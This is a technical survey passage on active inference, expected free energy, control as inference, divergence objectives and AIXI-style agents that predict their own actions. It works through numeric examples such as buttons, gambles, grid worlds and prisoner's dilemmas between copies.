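Researchers use several formulas for expected free energy and treat them as equivalent, which is part of the difficulty. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive four of these formulas from a single definition. Two are the readings given above. The other two, which are rearrangements of each other, measure risk by comparing forecast *states* with preferred states.

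All four formulas can be derived from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but the two state-based ones are upper bounds and don't generally equal the other two. Deriving those bounds also requires the preferred distribution to have the same likelihood as the generative model, which means the agent must want each state to produce the observations it normally produces.

This condition rules out some ordinary preferences. Suppose the agent's only sensor shows the right colour 60% of the time. Even if the machine were certainly in state A, the agent would see green only 60% of the time, so no preference about states can correspond to seeing green 80% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives "probabilities" of 2 for state A and −1 for state B. The problem disappears only if preferences over observations are chosen to suit the sensor, or if the sensor loses no information.

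Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice of formula changes behaviour, but it does for the three buttons. Under the 90% test, preferring green with a probability of 0.8 corresponds to preferring state A with a probability of 0.875. If we give the agent that preference about states, all three buttons have the same risk, 0.41, because none of them changes the state. The scores then differ only in ambiguity, and are 0.74 for the test, 0.91 for the steady button and 1.11 for the coin. This agent therefore presses the test, whereas the agent that wanted green light pressed the steady button.

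The state-based score has a published derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. This derivation doesn't justify the observation-based formulas, because they are lower bounds on that score, and minimising a quantity doesn't guarantee minimising a lower bound on it. Champion and colleagues conclude that one possible root has a justification but yields only two of the four formulas, while the other yields all four but has no justification.

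Friston and colleagues say the formula for expected free energy comes from a later version of the free energy principle, which is based on the probabilities of whole paths through time. According to Champion and colleagues, that derivation applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, whose senses are close to perfect. In such systems, ambiguity is negligible whatever the agent does, and the rival formulas coincide. Friston's group keeps the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek out situations where observations are clear. Agents with noisy senses most need to decide where to look, but for them the term remains an extra assumption.

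### Adding curiosity to the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries approached the problem from the other end. They looked for additions to the generative model that would make ordinary free energy minimisation produce expected free energy, and found that three extra factors are enough. They call them epistemic priors:

- p(plan) ∝ exp(entropy of the states it could lead to), which favours plans that keep many futures open;
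- p(state) ∝ exp(−entropy of the observations there), which favours states with predictable observations;
- p(observation, state) ∝ exp(information gained about the parameters), which favours observations that would teach the agent about fixed features of its environment.

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, so it is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. The free energy of the enlarged model is exactly the sum of the average expected free energy of the agent's plans and a complexity penalty for beliefs that depart from the model's predictions.

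This proves that an agent can plan with expected free energy by doing inference, but not that the free energy principle requires it to. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the factors to give this result. Each factor depends on the beliefs the agent is trying to infer, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense, and the agent has to adjust the factors and beliefs until they are consistent with each other. The practical benefit is that engineers can use standard methods of approximate inference instead of scoring plans one by one.

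In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues show that the epistemic priors still don't turn inference into planning. An agent that infers its actions and the resulting states together can assume lucky events that it cannot cause, as the next section explains. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and others published the remedy in 2024, which is to add a penalty on uncertainty about which action to take in each state. Minimising the corrected objective amounts to choosing the best policy.

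With H for average entropy, x for states, u for actions, y for observations and θ for parameters, the complete objective at each step adds these terms to the free energy of the model with preferences:

H(u | previous x) + 2H(y | x, θ) − H(x | previous x, u) − H(y | x).

The first term is the planning correction, and the others are the epistemic priors in another form. One of the two H(y | x, θ) terms penalises ambiguity. The other combines with −H(y | x) to reward information about the parameters. The term −H(x | previous x, u) rewards keeping a range of future states possible.

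### Tests in three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues compared versions of this objective in three small worlds with unknown layouts. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross ice with hidden holes, and a scan makes all later observations nearly perfect. In RockSample, it can sample rocks, which may be good or bad, or leave for a fixed reward, and each check of a rock gives one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. Breezes, smells and glitter guide it, and a scan sharpens these signals for one step only. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes.

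| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with preferences only | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With that and the reward for open futures | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without the reward for learning parameters | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full objective | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

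The last two rows show two different reasons for an agent to gather information. In Frozen Lake, a scan makes every later state less ambiguous, so even the earlier method learned to scan. In RockSample, a check changes only what the agent knows about the rock. Only the agent with the full objective checked rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. Every other version walked straight to the exit, because sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average.

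The experiments support the information-seeking terms better than they support the claim that an agent needs both kinds of correction. Every method in the table except plain inference includes the planning correction, so the table can't show what the epistemic terms do without it. The earlier paper by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries provides some of the missing evidence, which casts some doubt on the claim. In DoorKey, where an agent with a narrow view has to find a key and unlock a door, inference with preferences alone succeeded in 4% of episodes. Adding either the planning correction or the epistemic priors alone raised this to 89%. In the maze with the cue, the epistemic priors alone gave 100% success, so the case for combining the two corrections is so far mathematical rather than experimental.

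Nuijten and de Vries found that the epistemic priors fail if the agent's beliefs about its future actions can't depend on future states. The agent may then look for information, but it can't plan to use what it finds.

The worlds in the table are tiny. Nuijten and colleagues give the number of possible layouts for two of them, and neither has more than a few dozen. The method is also not guaranteed to converge, and they had to tune a damping factor by hand for each world. Nuijten and de Vries have since used the corrected objective with learned neural models, which a later section covers.

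### How ordinary planners value information

The standard theory of planning under partial observability assigns values to an agent's beliefs. It treats the agent's current belief as the state, works out how each possible observation would change it, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy, called Bayes-optimal, will give up some reward to get information if the information leads to enough reward later. Friston and colleagues argue that conventional reinforcement learning can't capture curiosity, because it assigns values to states of the world, whereas information gain depends on the agent's beliefs. Their argument applies to planners that ignore what they don't know, but not to planners that assign values to beliefs.

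If rewards are log-preferences, pressing the test button yields 0.42 nats less than pressing the steady button. A Bayes-optimal planner presses it only if knowing the state will increase later reward by more than that. An active inference agent calculates a gap of only 0.05 nats between the buttons, even if it will never use the test result.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains that an agent that scores fixed plans forecasts its beliefs as if no future observation would change them. With reward alone, it would undervalue looking, because it doesn't account for how an observation now could improve its later actions. The information bonus partly corrects this. Wei proves a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, and concludes that expected free energy approximates that policy. But the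 bonus may also distract the agent from its task by giving it credit for learning.

In the experiments above, the planners that lost to active inference didn't properly anticipate their own learning. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test a planner that does anticipate what it will learn, and which therefore checks rocks without any bonus for curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues didn't include such a planner. Their results show that the information terms correct a short-sighted planner, but not whether adding these terms works better or takes less computation than planning over beliefs.

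Kouw's alternative gives information gain an explicit weight in planning. The agent pursues its preferences under the constraint that its expected information gain is at least as large as the entropy of its preference prior, and the algorithm solves for the weight that meets this constraint. If the weight is zero, the agent plans without regard to information gain, and if it is one, the objective is exactly expected free energy.

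In one of Kouw's tests, an agent has to make a detour to a cue that shows which of two goals gives the reward. An agent using standard expected free energy never made the detour, because the delay outweighed the value of the information, and it reached the right goal in 45% of trials. Kouw's agent always visited the cue and succeeded in 84%. (The minimum was impossible to meet in this test, so the weight rose to its cap of 1,000.) But as with the three buttons, whether the standard agent sought information depended on the strength of its preferences. When Kouw changed them to penalize a wrong guess more heavily, it visited the cue every time and failed only once in 200 trials.

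Another of Kouw's tests shows the distraction that Wei describes. An agent could visit a cue that revealed the right goal or try a gate that led to an unknown place. Kouw's agent tried the gate on each of the first 29 trials, guessed at the goal and was right 34% of the time. Once it had learned enough about the gate, it switched to the cue and was then right on every trial. An agent using standard expected free energy with a reward for novelty stopped trying the gate after 15 trials. An agent that already knew where the gate led went to the cue from the start and never chose the wrong goal.

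## What happens when agent and world must match one target distribution?

Expected free energy combines a drive for preferred outcomes with a drive for information, and researchers disagree about what justifies the combination. Hafner and colleagues instead start from one objective, the Action Perception Divergence, and try to derive both drives from it. This is the KL divergence from the actual distribution of what happens to an agent to a target distribution of what should happen. The agent can lower it by revising its beliefs or by acting.

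### One divergence and its parts

Let x be everything the agent senses, and z the things inside it that can vary, such as its beliefs about hidden states, its actions or its skills. The actual distribution p(x, z) gives the probability of each combination. The agent controls only part of this distribution, because it can change its beliefs and its policy but not the laws of its environment. The target distribution τ(x, z) gives the probability that each combination should have. The agent minimises

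KL(p, τ) = E[ ln p(x, z) − ln τ(x, z) ],

where E is the average over what actually happens. We can split this into

KL(p, τ) = E[ KL(p(z|x), τ(z)) ] − E[ ln τ(x|z) ] + E[ ln p(x) ].

In perception, the agent can't change inputs that have already arrived, so the last term is constant. The first two terms make up variational free energy, which the agent lowers by improving its beliefs.

Reward seeking comes from future inputs, which the agent can influence. Suppose we leave out z and make the target proportional to the exponential of the reward. Minimizing the divergence then means maximizing the sum of the expected reward and the entropy of the inputs, so the agent seeks both reward and variety. To get an agent that seeks only reward, Hafner and colleagues multiply the target by the agent's input distribution. This cancels the entropy term, but the target then changes whenever the agent changes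 its behaviour.

Exploration shows up when we split the divergence the other way:

KL(p, τ) = E[ KL(p(x|z), τ(x)) ] − E[ ln τ(z|x) − ln p(z) ].

The last bracket measures how much easier it is to guess z after seeing x. If z is a hidden state or a parameter of the world model, the bracket is the expected information gain. When τ(z|x) is only approximate, it is a lower bound on that gain.

The same bracket can reward an agent for learning skills. Suppose a robot picks one of four skills at random and follows it for a minute. If each skill takes the robot to a different corner of the room, an observer can tell which skill it used from where it ends up, and the bracket equals ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If all four lead to the same corner, the bracket is zero. The robot therefore has a reason to learn skills with different results, even without a task. If z stands for the agent's actions instead of its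 skill, the bracket measures how clearly those actions show in what the agent later senses, a quantity researchers call empowerment.

These terms appear only if the target links x and z. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses a target without that link, which multiplies the exponential of the reward by the environment's real dynamics and a fixed prior over actions. The dynamics are in both distributions and cancel, which leaves

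KL(p, τ) = E[ KL(policy, action prior) ] − E[ reward ] + constant.

If the action prior is uniform, the agent gives up some reward to keep its actions random. It explores by varying its actions, without regard to what it might learn.

According to Hafner and colleagues, the joint divergence equals expected free energy minus the entropy of the inputs, so adding that entropy to the target recovers active inference. An active inference agent with nothing left to learn settles on the most probable input, while an agent that minimises the divergence tries to reproduce the whole distribution. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also proposes a single divergence for perception and action, which matches variational free energy for perception but differs from expected free energy for action.

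### The order of the distributions and targets out of reach

KL(p, τ) averages over what the agent does, so the agent can estimate it from experience, whereas KL(τ, p) averages over what the agent should do. Both are zero when the agent matches its target distribution, but they rank failures differently.

Suppose a robot should end up in the left room 49.5% of the time, in the right room 49.5% of the time and at the bottom of the stairs 1% of the time. Its only two policies are to always go left and to wander, which leads to each of the three places equally often.

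| Policy | KL(actual, target) | KL(target, actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.70 | infinite |
| Wander | 0.91 | 0.36 |

In the order that Hafner and colleagues use, the robot goes left. This order heavily penalizes outcomes that the target makes very unlikely, but penalizes much less for leaving out an outcome that the target includes. In the opposite order, the robot wanders and falls down the stairs a third of the time, because never visiting the room on the right would carry an infinite penalty. Hafner and colleagues note that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived Thompson sampling from the opposite order. A Thompson sampling agent picks each policy with the probability that it is the best one.

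When an agent can't reach its target, it settles for the closest distribution that its environment allows, which Hafner and colleagues call its niche. If the target is a flexible world model, the agent sees inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them. Hafner and colleagues suggest that powerful world models could therefore make task rewards optional. But their paper contains no experiments, and a robot that seeks inputs it can learn to predict has no particular reason to do a useful task such as sweeping the floor.

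A target that assigns zero probability to an outcome causes a different problem. If the stairs have a target probability of zero and every route carries some risk of falling, KL(p, τ) is infinite for every policy, so the robot can't use it to choose a policy.

### Which objectives make an agent curious?

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides objectives into two classes. An evidence objective maximises the average log-probability of the agent's observations under its preference prior. A divergence objective minimises the KL divergence from the forecast observations to that prior. In one simulation, the preference prior had two peaks. An agent with an evidence objective concentrated its whole forecast in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while one with a divergence objective reproduced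 both peaks almost exactly.

Divergence and evidence objectives differ by the entropy of the observations, which a divergence objective rewards. This entropy is the information that observations carry about hidden states plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew those states. Millidge and colleagues conclude that information seeking comes from divergence objectives, not evidence objectives. They place control as inference, described below, in the evidence class. KL control belongs to the divergence class, but researchers have applied it only where the agent can see the state, so there is no hidden state to learn about.

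A divergence objective rewards noise as much as information, though, so it can't separate the coin from the test in the three-button example. Expected free energy separates them by adding a penalty for ambiguity, and so belongs to neither class. With exact inference, it lies between the divergence and the expected surprise. (The paper says that expected free energy is an upper bound on the divergence only when information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. Its own equation gives the opposite condition, which always holds for discrete observations.)

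### Planning by assuming success

Control as inference applies planning as inference to rewards. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to each time step. The probability that this variable is true is the exponential of the reward at that step, with rewards shifted by a constant so that none is above zero. The agent assumes that all these variables are true and uses Bayes' rule to infer its actions. Under this assumption, the probability of a course of events is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward.

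If the agent's actions fully determine what happens, this works well, and the course with the most reward is the most probable. Chance causes trouble. Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.5. If the agent considers both actions equally likely beforehand, their weights are

- safe: e¹ = 2.72
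- gamble: 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ = 15.74

The agent therefore gambles with probability 15.74 / 18.46, or 85%. Winning accounts for 94% of the gamble's weight. By assuming that things went well, the agent also infers that it was lucky, and it chooses as if it would be lucky again.

The same error affects longer plans. In ordinary planning, the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state. Here the agent replaces that average with ln E[exp(value)], so one excellent but unlikely outcome can outweigh many bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference". *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) also calls control-as-inference risk-seeking, but finds that the optimism can help an agent explore.

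### When the optimism is justified

Levine explains that the agent plans as if it could change the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far it changes them. In some problems it can change them. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, study KL control, where a system would drift in a certain way if left alone. The agent is penalised for unwanted states and for the KL divergence from the drift to the behaviour it imposes. The best behaviour is the drift weighted by the exponential of minus the state penalties, so finding it is an inference problem. They used this to plan how to move and stack blocks, with random moves as the drift. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) states the underlying assumption that the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly,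 not just an action.

If a gambler could shift the odds subject to this penalty, raising the chance of winning from 10% to 94% would incur a penalty of 1.96 nats and bring an average reward of 4.71. The net gain of 2.76 would be much better than the safe reward of 1. An ordinary gambler can't shift the odds, so the same calculation gives the wrong answer.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by keeping the real dynamics in the agent's plan and letting inference change only the policy. This replaces the average of the exponential with the exponential of the average. The safe action still has a weight of e¹ = 2.72, but the gamble's weight falls to e^0.5 = 1.65, so the agent gambles 38% of the time.

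It still gambles that often because the objective also rewards random actions. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, so that they matter more than randomness, the repaired agent gambles less than 1% of the time, while the unrepaired one gambles almost always. The repair has a theoretical drawback, since the agent no longer simply conditions on success. The planning correction in the last section deals with the same problem.

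Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies conditioning on success, in which an agent copies the actions from its successful runs. These runs contain lucky events as well as good actions, but the agent copies only the actions. Russo proves that this never makes the policy worse, provided that the probability of counting a run as a success is proportional to its reward.

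In our example, the safe action then counts as a success 20% of the time and the gamble 10%. An agent that starts by choosing at random would end up gambling a third of the time. If only a reward of 5 counted as success, it would always gamble. The exponential has a milder form of the same fault, because it makes a reward of 5 count about 55 times as much as a reward of 1.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of gambling | Average reward |
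|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0.75 |
| Inference with exponential rewards | 85% | 0.57 |
| The same, with the dynamics fixed | 38% | 0.81 |
| Copying successes counted in proportion to reward | 33% | 0.83 |
| Maximising expected reward | 0% | 1.00 |

Copying successes is safe but can be very slow. Russo calculates that when two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better option.

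### What the repair leaves out

Holding the dynamics fixed assumes that the agent knows them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which it doesn't. One action gives a reward of 1, and many others give slightly less. Another action always gives either 2 or −2, but the agent doesn't know which. By trying it once, the agent gives up at most 3 in reward compared with the action that gives 1, and it learns which is true. An agent with many rounds ahead should therefore try it immediately.

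An agent using control as inference considers only the unknown action's average reward, which is 0. If it has 100 actions and uses the exponential weights above, it tries the unknown one about once in 270 rounds. A Thompson sampling agent that gives the two cases equal probability has a 50% chance of trying it in the first round. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) traces the failure to the exponential of reward, which leaves out the agent's uncertainty about the rewards. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a variable for whether the agent is uncertain, so that the agent explores when it knows little and seeks reward when it knows more.

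Hafner and colleagues suggest that their information gain term might solve this problem. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that such a term isn't enough. They prove that on some tasks, standard active inference and control as inference both fall short of the best policy, and that the total shortfall of each grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

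Information gain shrinks too fast. After N tries of an action, the information from another try falls roughly as 1/N, but the likely error in the agent's estimate of the action's value falls only as 1/√N. After 100 tries, the information gain has fallen to about a hundredth and the error to about a tenth. An agent that gets poor results from the best action by chance may therefore stop trying it for good. Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it to the size of the rewards. With a fixed goal, the modified agent has no better guarantee than a standard method based on counting visits, but it has an advantage over one leading method when the agent's past data influence which goals it gets next.

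### Does the divergence explain agency?

Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can describe any system that has reached a steady state, because we can always take its actual distribution as the target. A stone at the bottom of a pond, for example, perfectly minimises the divergence between the two, so describing a system's behaviour this way is not evidence that it has a goal.

To explain behaviour with a divergence objective, we need to measure the target separately, in advance. Millidge and colleagues argue that these objectives explain probability matching, in which people choose an option that pays off 90% of the time on only about 90% of trials, and one that pays off 10% of the time on the rest. Matching in this way wins 82% of the time, whereas always choosing the better option would win 90%. If the target concerns only winning and losing, it must therefore set the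 probability of winning at exactly 0.82 to explain matching. With a target of 0.9 or more, the same objective favours choosing the better option every time.

Knowing the target distribution isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The agent that gambles 85% of the time and the one that gambles 38% of the time minimise the same divergence to the same target. They differ only because the first is allowed to change the odds of winning in its plan. The framework is useful for comparing objectives, and it shows why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives an agent no drive to gather information. But whoever applies it has to supply the target and specify what the agent can control.

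## What changes when a model predicts the agent's own actions?

The agents in the last section treated their actions as free choices and calculated the consequences of each. An agent with a joint model also predicts its own actions. Most of the theory of such agents modifies Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which does not predict its own actions.

### AIXI and its free inputs

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives simple ones more weight. If the shortest program for an environment ν has K bits, its starting weight is 2^−K, so a 10-bit environment gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. If h is the history so far, its forecast is the weighted average

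ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

After each percept, Bayes' rule raises the weights w of the environments that predicted it well. To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible future sequence of actions and percepts and finds the policy with the highest expected reward.

AIXI learns fast if the real environment is among its hypotheses. If we measure its error at each step as the KL divergence from the true probabilities to its forecast, the expected total error over an unlimited lifetime is at most K bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 1,000 bits. This bound holds even if the environment keeps changing.

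In the formula, the action appears only to the right of the bar. AIXI has no probability for its next action, and taking an action doesn't change its weights. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because none of its hypotheses allows a room to change its actions. AIXI also can't consider that something might rewrite its program, and no computer inside the world it models could carry out its calculations.

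### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps AIXI's beliefs about the environment and adds a self-model. The self-model is a weighted average over policies that predicts the agent's next action from its past ones. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h, a), the reward it expects after history h if it takes action a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts.

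Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead. At first, its self-model is poor, and the agent chooses actions slightly better than the ones the model predicts. The self-model then learns to predict these better actions, and the agent's next choices improve on those, so one step of planning gradually has the effect of two, then three. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, similarly searches ahead and then trains its policy to predict the result of the search.

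Catt and colleagues prove that the reward Self-AIXI expects under its own beliefs about the environment approaches the highest those beliefs allow. The proof assumes that the real environment is among Self-AIXI's hypotheses, that its own policy is among the policies in its self-model, and that it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this last condition means that the gap between how well it could do and how well it predicts it will do isn't much wider after an unusual action than after its usual ones.

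Wyeth shows how this last condition can fail. An agent that swims well wants to get from one island to another. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. Once in the water, the agent would choose to swim. But if its self-model gives that a 0.4 chance, jumping in looks worth 0.4, so the agent stays and never finds out what it would do in the water. AIXI would jump, because it plans its own swimming instead of predicting whether it will swim.

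Meulemans and colleagues disproved Catt and colleagues' conjecture that only exotic cases would break the condition. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring simplicity, for which the agent never reaches the best policy. The agent can avoid this problem by planning further ahead as time goes on.

An agent's doubt about its own behaviour holds it back on the island but would help the robot. A self-predicting robot can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them, provided its history records what it really did. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

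Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts and its beliefs about itself only on actions, so its own behaviour never counts as evidence about the environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, an agent without this separation. It uses a single simplicity-weighted distribution over programs that produce the whole history, including the agent's actions. A program that predicts those actions well gains weight, which also gives its predictions of percepts more influence.

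The negative result concerns an extremely simple environment that returns the agent's last action as the next percept. AIXI's own distribution learns this whatever the agent does. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that under the joint distribution, the probability that the next percept will match the action does not converge to 1 for some sequences of actions.

No program can produce such a sequence of actions. If one could, there would be a program for the whole history, and the joint distribution would learn it. We can't rule these sequences out in advance, because joint AIXI's actions come from its planning, which is harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case for the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence that defeats it.

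The positive result depends on rescaling the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. They can add up to less than one because some programs stop after a while, and the remainder is the probability that the history ends. With rescaling, the joint distribution learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Together, the two results show that the agent in the simple environment falls short of full confidence because it keeps giving some probability to there being no next percept, not because it comes to expect the wrong one. Whether rescaling also helps in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

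### When the other player may be a copy

Meulemans and colleagues apply their joint model, whose hypotheses are whole universes, to worlds that contain several learning agents. The weighted average over universes splits into a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given that action. At each step, the agent

1. chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the environment model;
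2. raises the weights of the universes that made this action likely;
3. receives a percept and updates the weights again.

The ideal version plans all its future actions and ignores the self-model when it chooses. A version that needs less compute plans a few steps and then relies on the self-model, like Self-AIXI. Both take account of step 2 while still deciding, so they make a separate forecast of what the other agents are doing for each possible action. This treats the agent's own action as evidence, which is disputed, as the next section explains.

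We can see the effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that the agent's opponent is an exact copy of it with probability q, and otherwise cooperates half the time. A copy makes the same choice as the agent, so the expected payoffs are

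- cooperate: 3q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 + 1.5q
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

The agent does better by cooperating when 3.5q is more than 1.5, which means when q exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Probability that the opponent is a copy | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 0.43 (3/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that holds the opponent's choice fixed while it compares its own options defects whatever q is. Its payoff from defecting is 2 higher than from cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 higher if the opponent defects.

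The agent's starting value for q comes from its preference for simple hypotheses. A description of a universe with two identical agents has to include the agent's program only once, so it is roughly half as long as a description of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with weights like AIXI's, the agent's beliefs about itself are never independent of its beliefs about the rest of the world, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity.

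If the game repeats, the agent also learns about q. Two copies that care only about the current round and start with q = 0.1 both defect at first. A player who wasn't a copy would have made the same move only half the time, so the odds that the opponent is a copy double, from 1:9 to 2:9. After three rounds the odds are 8:9 and q is 0.47, high enough that both players cooperate from then on. In a similar example by Meulemans and colleagues, the alternative to a copy is an unrelated agent that always defects. Copies that start with too low a value for q then defect forever, because matching defections can't rule out that alternative.

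Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues propose the "subjective embedded equilibrium", which mutual cooperation between copies of the same agent does satisfy. Each agent's policy must be the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' choices are correlated with its own, and what happens must match those beliefs. They prove that in repeated games, agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, provided that the real universe is among their hypotheses. A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, requires all the agents to share one account of how their policies depend on each other.

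An agent can cooperate with its twin without self-prediction. A conventional agent might suspect that its environment copies its actions, and it would then cooperate because it thinks its choice causes the twin's. That belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that once agents have to learn how percepts depend on their actions, the embedded and conventional versions of the subjective equilibrium are mathematically equivalent. They reply that simplicity favours the hypothesis of identical agents, whereas the copying environment is ad hoc. That reply isn't very convincing in a game this small, because an environment that returns the agent's own action is about as simple as an environment can be.

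### Can the hypotheses include a world with the agent in it?

All the convergence results above assume that the agent's hypotheses include the real world, which researchers call having a grain of truth. This assumption fails for AIXI when its world contains another AIXI. A program can approximate AIXI's forecasts from below, getting closer the longer it runs, but AIXI's choices are harder to compute, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent that makes them. Self-AIXI has the same problem when predicting its own actions. Catt and colleagues assumed that its self-model included its policy, but didn't give a set of policies for which this is true.

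Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. The new hypothesis changes the forecasts and therefore the best policy, which may also be missing from the list. We therefore need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason about it.

One answer uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may itself consult the same oracle, which can create a paradox. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if the oracle answers no, it outputs 1, so any fixed answer is wrong. To avoid this, a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p.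 In this example, it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. A program with access to one can plan as AIXI does, using all programs with the same access as its hypotheses. These hypotheses include worlds that contain such planners. The same method gives Self-AIXI a model of itself that includes its policy.

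Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, separate models of agent and environment assign the same probabilities as a joint model, up to a constant factor. On his account, an agent that starts with separate models can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and one that starts with a joint model can learn that it isn't. The constant may be very large, though, so the choice of model could still matter to an agent with little experience, such as one playing a single prisoner's dilemma.

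Meulemans and colleagues offer a second construction, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle reports whether the agent's own forecast, given a history, assigns the next symbol a probability above p. The agent can find that probability by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries narrow it to about one part in a thousand. The forecast averages over programs that can query the same oracle, and they prove that a consistent forecast of this kind exists.

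Each construction has drawbacks. A reflective oracle has to split the probability that a program never finishes between the outputs 0 and 1. This split can be arbitrary, which slightly distorts the forecasts. The reflective universal inductor leaves that probability out, but all the agents that use it must start with the same weights. They can also query it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can't plan over an unlimited future.

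### Forecasts for actions the agent never takes

To compare its options, an agent needs a forecast for every action, including those it is sure it won't take. In a joint model of actions and percepts, the forecast of a percept given an action is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, this forecast is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

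Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring every possible history to have nonzero probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This is easy to achieve, for instance by including among the agent's hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random. The division is then always possible, but its result may depend on hypotheses the agent considers very unlikely.

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma might be almost certain that it and its opponent will both cooperate, for a payoff of 3. It gives a probability of two in a million to both defecting, and one in a million to defecting alone. It therefore expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 1/3 if it defects, so its expected payoff from defecting is (1/3) × 5 + (2/3) × 1 = 2.33. This is less than 3, so it cooperates. If the two tiny probabilities were swapped, the expected payoff from defecting would rise to 3.67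 and the agent would defect. The swap reverses the decision even though it changes no forecast of what the players will do by more than one in a million.

For an agent that is completely certain, Meulemans and colleagues define the missing forecasts as limits. They take a series of models that give the unlikely action ever smaller probabilities, and use the value its forecast approaches. But different series can approach different values. Cooperation is best in the limit if the two players always defect together along the series, while defection is best if the agent always defects alone.

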